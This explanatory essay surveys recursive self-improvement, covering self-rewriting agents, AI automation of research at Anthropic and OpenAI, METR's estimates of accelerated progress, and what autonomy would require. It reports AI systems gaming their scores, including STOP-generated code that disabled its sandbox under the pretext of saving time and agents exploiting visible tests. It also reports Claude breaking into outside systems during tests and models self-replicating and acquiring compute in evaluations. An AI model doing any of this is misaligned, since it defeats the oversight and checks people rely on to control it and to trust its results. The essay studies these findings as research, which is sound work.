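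| STOP | The program that improves programs | Researchers | A test program | With GPT-4, but not with weaker models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Researchers | Coding tests | Yes, during a run of 80 steps |
| AlphaEvolve | Google's software | Engineers | Automatic tests | Separate gains, not one continuing loop |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Weco | Hidden test data | Until step 85 of 99 |
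| Multi-Agent Self-Supervision | Team instructions and weights | Researchers | The model itself | Over two cycles, on research tasks |

People decided what counted as better in each of these systems, so none of them needed to choose its own goals. The claim that GPT could improve itself can therefore be true even if GPT has no goals of its own.

Several of the systems set subgoals. For example, when a Darwin Gödel Machine agent detected that it was editing files clumsily, it could decide to build a better editing tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² both decided which part of the code to improve, so the view reported in Der Spiegel (2026), that people still make this decision, is no longer true of every system. But neither system could decide that coding or research was the wrong thing to get better at. Zhang and colleagues also decided in advance to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine after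 80 steps.

R-Zero's Challenger comes closest to choosing goals, because it generates the problems that the Solver trains on. But its freedom was limited, because the researchers instructed it to write maths problems and set the formula for what made a problem good.

### What a weak score does to the loop

A self-improvement loop improves whatever its score measures, which may not be what people wanted. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) describe a robotics study in which one change after another passed its tests but the robot never completed the task. In another study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, while the model's accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same.

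Because scores are noisy, a loop that tries many changes will sometimes keep one that was only lucky. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. A stricter statistical rule reduced that share to zero. Without such a rule, a bad change becomes the starting point for the next round. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) likewise warns that poor feedback can let errors build up from one round to the next.

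To improve itself, a system may need to get better at proposing changes as well as judging them. When Lee and colleagues replaced only the model's judge with GPT-5.5, the team's instructions improved less than when GPT-5.5 also proposed the changes.

### Gaming the score

Some changes raise a program's score without making it better at its task. In one STOP experiment, the code returned its predictions in a format that Zelikman and colleagues hadn't expected, and their scoring program calculated an accuracy of over 1,000%. They had also asked the improver to limit its calls to the language model. When they didn't strictly enforce the limit, programs that ignored it scored better, so the loop selected them.

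They then collected 10,000 proposed improvements each from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to see whether any would switch off the sandbox, the barrier that restricts what a program can do. GPT-4's proposals appeared to bypass it 0.42% of the time and GPT-3.5's 0.12%. Comments in the code described the change as a way to save time. A model can propose such a change without wishing to escape, because removing a restriction can look like an ordinary way to make a program faster.

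AIDE² shows that a loop can also reduce gaming. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to speed up small programs used in training AI, then checked whether the speed-ups carried over to real training runs. The original agent gamed the test in 55% of cases and the final agent in 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. AIDE²'s hidden scores may partly explain the drop, because a trick that works only on the visible test doesn't help an agent get selected. AIDE² also once repaired a faulty scoring program instead of exploiting it.

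Sakana AI, a company that worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, says it has seen changes that pass benchmarks but fail in use. It considers these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement.

### Why gains shrink

A system that learns from its own output can lose variety. Suppose a model writes 100 maths problems to train on, and each has a 2% chance of being about geometry. There is about a 13% chance that none of them will be. After training on a set with no geometry, the model may write even fewer geometry problems, and its own output can't easily bring them back. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which self-made data became narrower or made models worse. Data from outside the system can help, but then the system depends on whoever or whatever supplies it.

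Gains can also shrink because of the test used to measure them. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes how improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. An agent that solves every problem in a test gets the same score whether or not its next change is useful. Some researchers therefore let the test change along with the agent. This removes that limit but makes progress harder to judge, since a higher score on a new test may just mean that the test got easier.

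The model itself may also limit self-improvement. Most of the systems that rewrite code don't change the model's weights, so their scaffold can only make better use of abilities the model already has. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite the program that trains its model. They left this out because training such models takes a lot of computing power.

### Getting better at improving

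A system can improve for many rounds without getting better at making improvements, just as a person can get fitter by following the same exercise plan every week. Recursive self-improvement requires the system to also get better at improving itself.

Chen and colleagues describe a direct way to check this, which they call a swap test. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system a and the same budget, then compare the results:

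improver gain = S(I_later(a)) − S(I_earlier(a))

Suppose an earlier and a later improver each start with an agent that scores 40. If the earlier one raises the score to 45 and the later one raises it to 48, the improver gain is 3 points. Researchers can't measure this gain just by watching a normal run, because the agent may already score 60 by the time the later improver takes over, and the next few points may be much harder to add.

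Few studies compare improvers from the same starting point on the same budget. Chen and colleagues read 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four made this comparison. Only 22% of the 90 repeated the whole loop at least twice and properly tested the results. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and simulated agents, found that most systems improve themselves but few change the process that improves them.

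The Darwin Gödel Machine provides partial evidence that agents can become better at making improvements by rewriting themselves. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change. That version's gains soon tapered off, so letting agents rewrite themselves helped over the whole run. But the two versions were soon changing different agents, so the experiment didn't test whether the rewritten agents were better than the original at improving the same agent.

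During AIDE²'s eight-day run, the engineers' agent proposed every rewrite, so the improver never changed. Srikanth and colleagues later ran a swap test, in which the engineers' agent and one of the agents it had produced each tried to improve the same starting agent in three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.782 for the engineers' agent and 0.780 for the new one. The new agent seemed to reach its final level in about half as many steps, but the runs varied too much to support a conclusion, and a larger test would have cost too much.

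Lee and colleagues found better evidence. They had the original model carry out two sets of team instructions, one from the original model and one from the model after one cycle. The newer model's instructions led to better work in 64% of comparisons. Since the same model did the work each time, the difference must come from the instructions. However, the newer model had already trained on eight of the 12 tasks, so the result is less informative about how much its instructions would improve work on unfamiliar tasks.

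Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues similarly concluded in their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. They found that existing studies do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

A month later, Lee and colleagues reported results that weakly suggest acceleration. On three test tasks, the model after one cycle beat the original in 53.9% of the judgments that picked a winner, and the model after two cycles beat the one-cycle model in 60.8%. But two cycles and three tasks are very limited evidence. On ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 tasks, the gain shrank slightly, from 1.6 percentage points in the first cycle to 1.3 in the second.

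## How much of AI research do AI systems now carry out, and does the gain compound?

Most experiments in self-improvement change one agent or one small model. Building a commercial model is a much larger process, in which researchers choose ideas, write code, run experiments, train the model with enormous computing power and test the result. If AI takes over enough of that work, each model can help to build a better one without editing itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured how far AI has taken over this work among their own staff. METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic checking whether the company's models are improving faster as a result.

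### Writing code and running experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code staff added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Researchers also have to think of ideas and interpret results, and when code takes almost no effort to write, people write code they once wouldn't have bothered with. Kwa (2026) estimates that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Kwa presents this as a personal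 opinion that others at METR don't share.

Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a similar survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

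The answer also depends on what "four times" means. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt takes it to mean that Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. He considers a gain of that size very unlikely. Someone could write code four times as fast and still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

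Anthropic has better evidence from a test it repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

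The comparison between models is more informative than the number 52, which depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic says not to read 52 as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have already optimised the code behind a commercial model, so there is much less left to gain. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

A more open-ended project asked whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for controlling future AI. Anthropic scored the methods by how much of a performance gap they closed:

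share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Each method is measured by how much it closes the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% after proposing their own hypotheses, testing them and sharing what they found.

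The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, roughly ten times as long as two people would work in an ordinary week, and used about $18,000 of computing. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to models the size Anthropic sells. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment, setting subgoals on a scale that would have been hard to imagine from AutoGPT.

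### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic compares Claude's progress with an employee's career. A new engineer might have to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one has to find out why a network slows down under heavy load and choose how to investigate. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude does well at the first two kinds of work, but Anthropic reports that large gaps persist when it has to choose goals, in both engineering and research. Anthropic describes this as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor.

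One test came close to measuring this kind of judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude on a problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, had gone in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw the work up to each of these points and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

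Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With only 129 moments, chance could easily move either figure by about four points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had done badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. Anthropic also tried 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, the researchers would have to do badly more than about 68% of the time for the model to choose better overall (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%), which is hard to believe of professional researchers.

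The test also leaves out the most important choice, which is what to investigate. Someone had already decided that the crashing training run was worth looking into, and Claude only had to pick the next step. Getting better at picking such steps is progress in setting subgoals, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model could decide what Anthropic should study next year.

How much this gap matters depends on how AI research advances. A sceptic would say that choosing the right problem is most of the job, and that a system without this ability is just a very fast assistant. Anthropic replies that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, each researcher could direct far more work.

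This reply is persuasive about speed but less so about independence, because somebody still has to choose.

Choosing directions also limits the speed-up. If it took 5% of people's time before and still takes as long, the whole process can become at most 20 times as fast, even if everything else is instant. This is Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the parts of a process that haven't become faster limit the overall speed-up. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as Claude produces code faster than people can review it and staff have many more ideas than the company can pursue.

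### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked in OpenAI's research organisation. This figure measures running time, so time spent on a useless idea counts as much as time that led to a finding.

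The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Work in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text the agents produced. This measure may understate the agents' role in planning, since a decision that commits a month of computing can fit in one sentence. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

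A second *Research acceleration* report followed in November. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

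These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, a success rate of about half on two-to-four-hour tasks is far below what GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a work week would suggest. Real research tasks are often less clearly specified than METR's.

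The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI also rose, reaching a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too, so the count can't show how much of the increase came from the agents. Nor can it show whether the models improved any faster.

### Are the models improving faster?

METR addressed that question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using about fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

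The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later rise look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

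METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it is much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. METR also warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or language model can grade.

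Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing evidence, but readers have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version the company called it plausible that the pace had already doubled, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that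 those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could happen soon.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong contributor's running page of comments, offers a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic perhaps got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because they weren't good enough yet.

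This explanation fits the published scores well. It also explains why each company had one speed-up of about the same size, which the other explanation doesn't. But it can't easily account for METR's judgement that AI is the main cause today, which METR reached after seeing evidence that nostalgebraist hasn't seen. Both explanations could be partly right, with reinforcement learning starting the acceleration and AI assistance sustaining it.

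The acceleration could also include a one-off jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that they fit a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, but don't fit a jump alone. A company can't repeat a jump in model size as often as it likes, so treating the jump as part of a steady trend would inflate forecasts of future progress.

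Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different problem. METR ruled out the computing power used to train models, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy more of it so that they can run more experiments. Tadepalli uses a model that comes from Greenblatt:

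software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour means research work by people or AI, and compute means the computing power available for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so multiplying both inputs by the same number multiplies the pace of progress by that number. If only one input grows, each additional increase helps less.

| Labour | Compute for experiments | Pace of software progress |
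|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Unchanged | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | Unchanged | 2.1 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 2.9 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 10 times | Unchanged | 3.5 times |

A company's software progress could therefore double with about 3.5 times the labour and the same compute, or with twice as much of both. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra compute for experiments is counted, and adds that the result doesn't depend on this equation.

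The distinction matters for compounding even if AI deserves credit for chips bought because of its help. A better model can produce more research labour almost at once, whereas more chips require money, factories and electricity.

### How much faster are the researchers?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

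A model's capabilities depend on its software and on the compute used to train it. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra estimates that software progress has become two to three times as fast.

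Software progress depends on compute for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which makes each exponent 0.5, so labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up. Progress that is two to three times faster would therefore need four to nine times as much labour. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, it would need about 3.5 to 7.4 times as much.

Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Faster research uses them up sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from the company's internal models, though these reports have the same weaknesses as the earlier survey.

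The estimate assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate, which Tadepalli questions. If compute had doubled relative to that trend, the first step of the calculation would require only 2 to 4.5 times as much labour. Public data aren't enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

Cotra also argues that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause of the speedup. Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

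### When does a gain compound?

The gain from using AI in research compounds only if the faster progress produces models that speed up research further. If an AI tool doubles the speed of research and later models help no more than the first one did, progress continues at twice the old pace but doesn't accelerate.

The difference grows quickly. Suppose the pace doubles each time the models make what used to be two years of progress. At twice the original pace, the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a slower extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

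Both forecasts infer a lot from very little data. METR observed one change of pace at one company over one year, which can't show whether the next change will come sooner. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new pace. Even that wouldn't settle the question, because AI might have to help more each month just to offset ideas becoming harder to find.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a condition for self-sustaining growth in 2025. It uses a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency also doubles the amount of AI labour that the same chips can provide. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next two go like this:

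| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |

When AI does all the work, growth speeds up if r is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1, so full automation alone wouldn't guarantee the kind of intelligence explosion Good described. With an r of 2, the formula would give an unlimited number of doublings in less than two years. That is impossible, so r would have to fall or some other limit would have to apply.

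The condition is stricter if experiments need compute and the supply of compute is fixed. In Greenblatt's model, doubling only the labour makes research 1.46 times as fast, so r would have to be greater than about 1.8 (1 / 0.55) for growth to accelerate. A value of 1.5 would be enough in the simpler case but not in this one. But better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more of them. The true threshold may therefore lie between 1 and 1.8.

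Nobody knows the value of r well enough to say whether it exceeds that threshold. One could estimate it by comparing how many times software efficiency has doubled with how many times cumulative research has doubled. If efficiency doubled four times while research doubled three times, r would be about 1.3. But companies hired researchers and bought chips during the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. The returns may also change once AI systems do the research.

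In July 2026, METR published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new model of whether the feedback from AI systems doing AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself. The question remains open, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wild disagreement among experts. Some expect software improvements alone to produce several years of progress within one year, while others expect the feedback loop to stop because new ideas become harder to find or compute runs short.

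METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. A year is also too short to test what happens when AI does all the research. The formula for r assumes that AI does every step, but people at both Anthropic and OpenAI still choose what the research is for.

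## Would a general ability to set goals be enough for autonomy?

A general ability to set goals might not be enough for autonomy, because an agent that could set goals in any domain might still be unable to make progress without people. AI systems might also be able to improve themselves without setting goals. In that case, the original claim would be wrong that this ability is the one thing a text predictor lacks for self-improvement and autonomy.

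### How one ability could bring the others

Suppose the assistant planning the mother's birthday dinner finds that the best restaurant takes bookings only by phone and only in Portuguese, which the assistant doesn't speak. With a general ability to set subgoals, it could make learning Portuguese one of them. It could do the same with anything else it lacked, for example by looking for paid work if it needed money or buying computing power if it needed more. On this argument, a long list of things that GPT models can't do is no objection to the claim, because the model could work through the list itself.

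Humans are the obvious precedent. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares points out that humans reached the moon although evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. Whatever made early humans better at surviving also worked for physics, and humans now fly faster and higher than any bird. Soares expects AI to go through a similar "sharp left turn", in which a system suddenly starts to work well in domains far outside its training.

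He argues that this is because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, much as the same arithmetic applies to anything one can count, so a system that learns enough of these lessons can use them everywhere. He doesn't mean recursive self-improvement, since people overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

If Soares is right, a model could become capable in many domains at once, though agents' time horizons show no clear break of this kind so far. But his argument is about thinking well, not choosing goals, and he says the shared lessons don't determine what the system is trying to achieve. He expects it to end up with aims its developers never intended, but a system with the same general skills could also take its goals from whoever writes the prompt.

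Soares also reports the objection that humans may owe their lead over other animals to culture. Someone who grew up alone on an island wouldn't build a rocket, however clever they were. Language models already learn from what people have written down, so if culture made the difference, there is less reason to expect a similar jump in ability from AI.

A simpler weakness of the argument about Portuguese is that setting a goal doesn't achieve it. To learn Portuguese, the assistant must already be able to learn, to retain what it learns, and to judge whether its Portuguese is any good. A person who couldn't form new memories could resolve every morning to learn the language and still know none of it a year later. An agent can't easily acquire these three abilities by setting out to acquire them, so whether the ability to set goals is enough depends largely on whether the agent already has the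 other three.

### Remembering, and learning on the job

nostalgebraist's *autonomy: the missing AGI ingredient?* (2022) lists things that any truly general AI should be able to do. It should remember relevant events from years ago, reconsider them when new evidence comes in, and update its picture of the world while it is running. On learning that a war has ended, for instance, it should soon act accordingly in every context. It should keep its larger goals in mind while playing a video game, and it shouldn't conclude that it has a new task because somebody moved it to another room. nostalgebraist called the whole cluster "autonomy", and holding on to goals is only one part of it.

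Models in 2022 did almost none of this, but nobody had designed them to. Developers trained a model on a fixed body of text, froze its weights, and then used it to answer separate requests. nostalgebraist thought autonomy might require very different methods, which would put general AI further off, or just a few simple tricks that nobody had bothered to try. One commenter leaned towards simple tricks, noting that chatbots didn't know the current date but that developers could easily supply it. Another thought that better memory could let GPT-3 write a coherent novel without making it any more of an agent.

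Scaffolds have since supplied some of the items on the list. Agents keep notes, search their earlier work, and stick to an assigned goal for much longer than before. But reading notes about a skill is a poor substitute for practising it, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next student written instructions about what went wrong. No student would learn to play, however good the instructions became. When Patel wrote essays with a model, it picked up his preferences after a few paragraphs and lost them when the session ended.

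Patel also considered almost the same idea, that a model could acquire whatever it lacks. A smarter model might invent practice problems for a weak skill, or build an environment to rehearse in, and then train on the results. He thought this sounded really hard and wasn't sure it would work across many kinds of task. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any office work.

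R-Zero and SEAL, which write some of their own training material, are small-scale examples of self-improvement, but SEAL tends to forget what it learned earlier. The methods that companies use also have limits. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes a common one that adds a few trainable weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. It works for small updates but not for larger ones.

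*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, argues that models that keep updating their weights as they work may be closer than people assume. Patel was more cautious in a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026 but thought that matching people could take another five to ten years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but still can't be his video editor.

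Even a model that could learn this way could do so only if someone let it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual arrangement, in which a company collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and then releases it. The model doesn't learn while people are using it, so the company decides when it learns and from what. One advantage is that a safety test of a fixed model stays valid until the next update.

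### Knowing what worked

An agent that teaches itself also has to know which of its attempts were good. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the argument over Soares's essay, uses the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. AI can do something similar when a program can judge its attempts, such as by applying the rules of chess or checking a mathematical proof. No program can judge attempts at military strategy, moral philosophy or running a business.

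The quality of the assistant's training material depends on how well it judges its own work. Suppose it practises Portuguese by writing sentences and training on the ones it judges correct, and 30% of its sentences are correct. If it accepts 90% of the correct sentences and 10% of the wrong ones, about 79% of its training material will be right. If it accepts 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, only about 39% will be right, hardly better than the 30% it would get without checking.

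The review divides progress into producing ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. It argues that the public models of its time couldn't do all three together, because their poor memory made their poor judgement worse. A model that rejected a bad idea in one session might well return to it in the next.

A study from the summer of 2026 suggests that judgement remains a problem for AI agents. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes how researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to an AI conference. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. The agents could build what they needed to run experiments, but they made poor use of feedback and kept following approaches that had obviously failed.

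This seems to conflict with the evidence that reinforcement learning makes agents better at recovering from mistakes. The likely explanation is that a bad research idea can keep producing results for weeks without the error message that a broken program would produce.

Patel thinks this will hinder AI research less than most fields because AI research has many things to measure. Researchers can check a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in turning vague aims into measures that a model can't game. Patel answered that a real gain in general ability would show up on many measures at once. That makes gaming harder, but someone still has to notice when a model does well on all the measures but remains bad at the job.

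### Computing power, money and permission

An agent needs a computer to keep running. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested whether agents could get and keep one themselves. Its paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), defines autonomous replication and adaptation as an agent's ability to make money, turn money into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails.

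Researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave them 12 tasks that the researchers considered easier than surviving unaided. The simplest was to find a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was to retrain a small open model to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often wrote plausible plans and got many steps right, but failed when something unexpected came up. One agent, which had to trick a volunteer into giving away a password, researched a different person with the same name.

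The agents also refused some tasks, and the people overseeing them replaced the refusals with a promise to make a plan, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure the agents' abilities rather than their inclinations. They concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate on their own, but that the tests couldn't rule it out for the next generation.

Progress since then has been fast. Success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models tested in the third quarter of 2025 were fairly good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. The institute tested the models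 in simplified settings, thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

The newest assessment, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), reports that some models can already copy themselves from start to finish in simplified tests, and that much smaller ones may be only months behind. So the practical obstacles are much weaker than in 2023. But a copy has the same weights and weaknesses as the original, so replication gives an agent more workers and a better chance of surviving without improving the model itself.

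Permission is harder for an agent to get than money. A bank decides whether an agent may open an account, and an AI company decides whether it may change the code that trains its successor. An agent can ask for permission or get around the restriction, as Claude did when it broke into outside systems during tests. A better ability to set subgoals would help an agent find ways around restrictions, so requiring permission limits it only as far as people can enforce the requirement.

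### What full independence would take

Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, proposed a very strict standard of independence in January 2026. A set of AI systems is completely self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

The systems would need robots to repair power stations, cables and data centers just to stay switched on. They might at first run some more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient. But to keep growing, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new sources of power. As materials ran out, they would have to make scientific discoveries to find substitutes.

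Ability alone wouldn't make AI systems self-sufficient. If people died while they were still running the power stations by hand, even very capable systems might not have the robots to take over in time. Planned Obsolescence still says a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years.

The claim about GPT doesn't require an agent to be fully self-sufficient. People who live in cities count as autonomous, though hardly any of them could keep the electricity running alone. An agent that earned its own money and rented its own computers would depend on others about as much as a freelance programmer does. The important difference is that people could switch off the agent's computers if they could find them and agreed to do it.

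### Self-improvement without goals of its own

AI could improve itself without any system that has goals of its own. Eric Drexler argued this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a University of Oxford report. He suggested thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task. One might propose neural network designs, another might write the training code, and others might test the results or look for security holes. Each would get a task and a budget, deliver its result and stop.

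Better services would then speed up the development of still better ones. The technology as a whole would improve recursively, even if no single system rewrote itself or had the goal of doing so. Drexler didn't deny that people could also build agents with open-ended goals, but he argued that they wouldn't need to, because AI research, like other engineering, consists of limited tasks.

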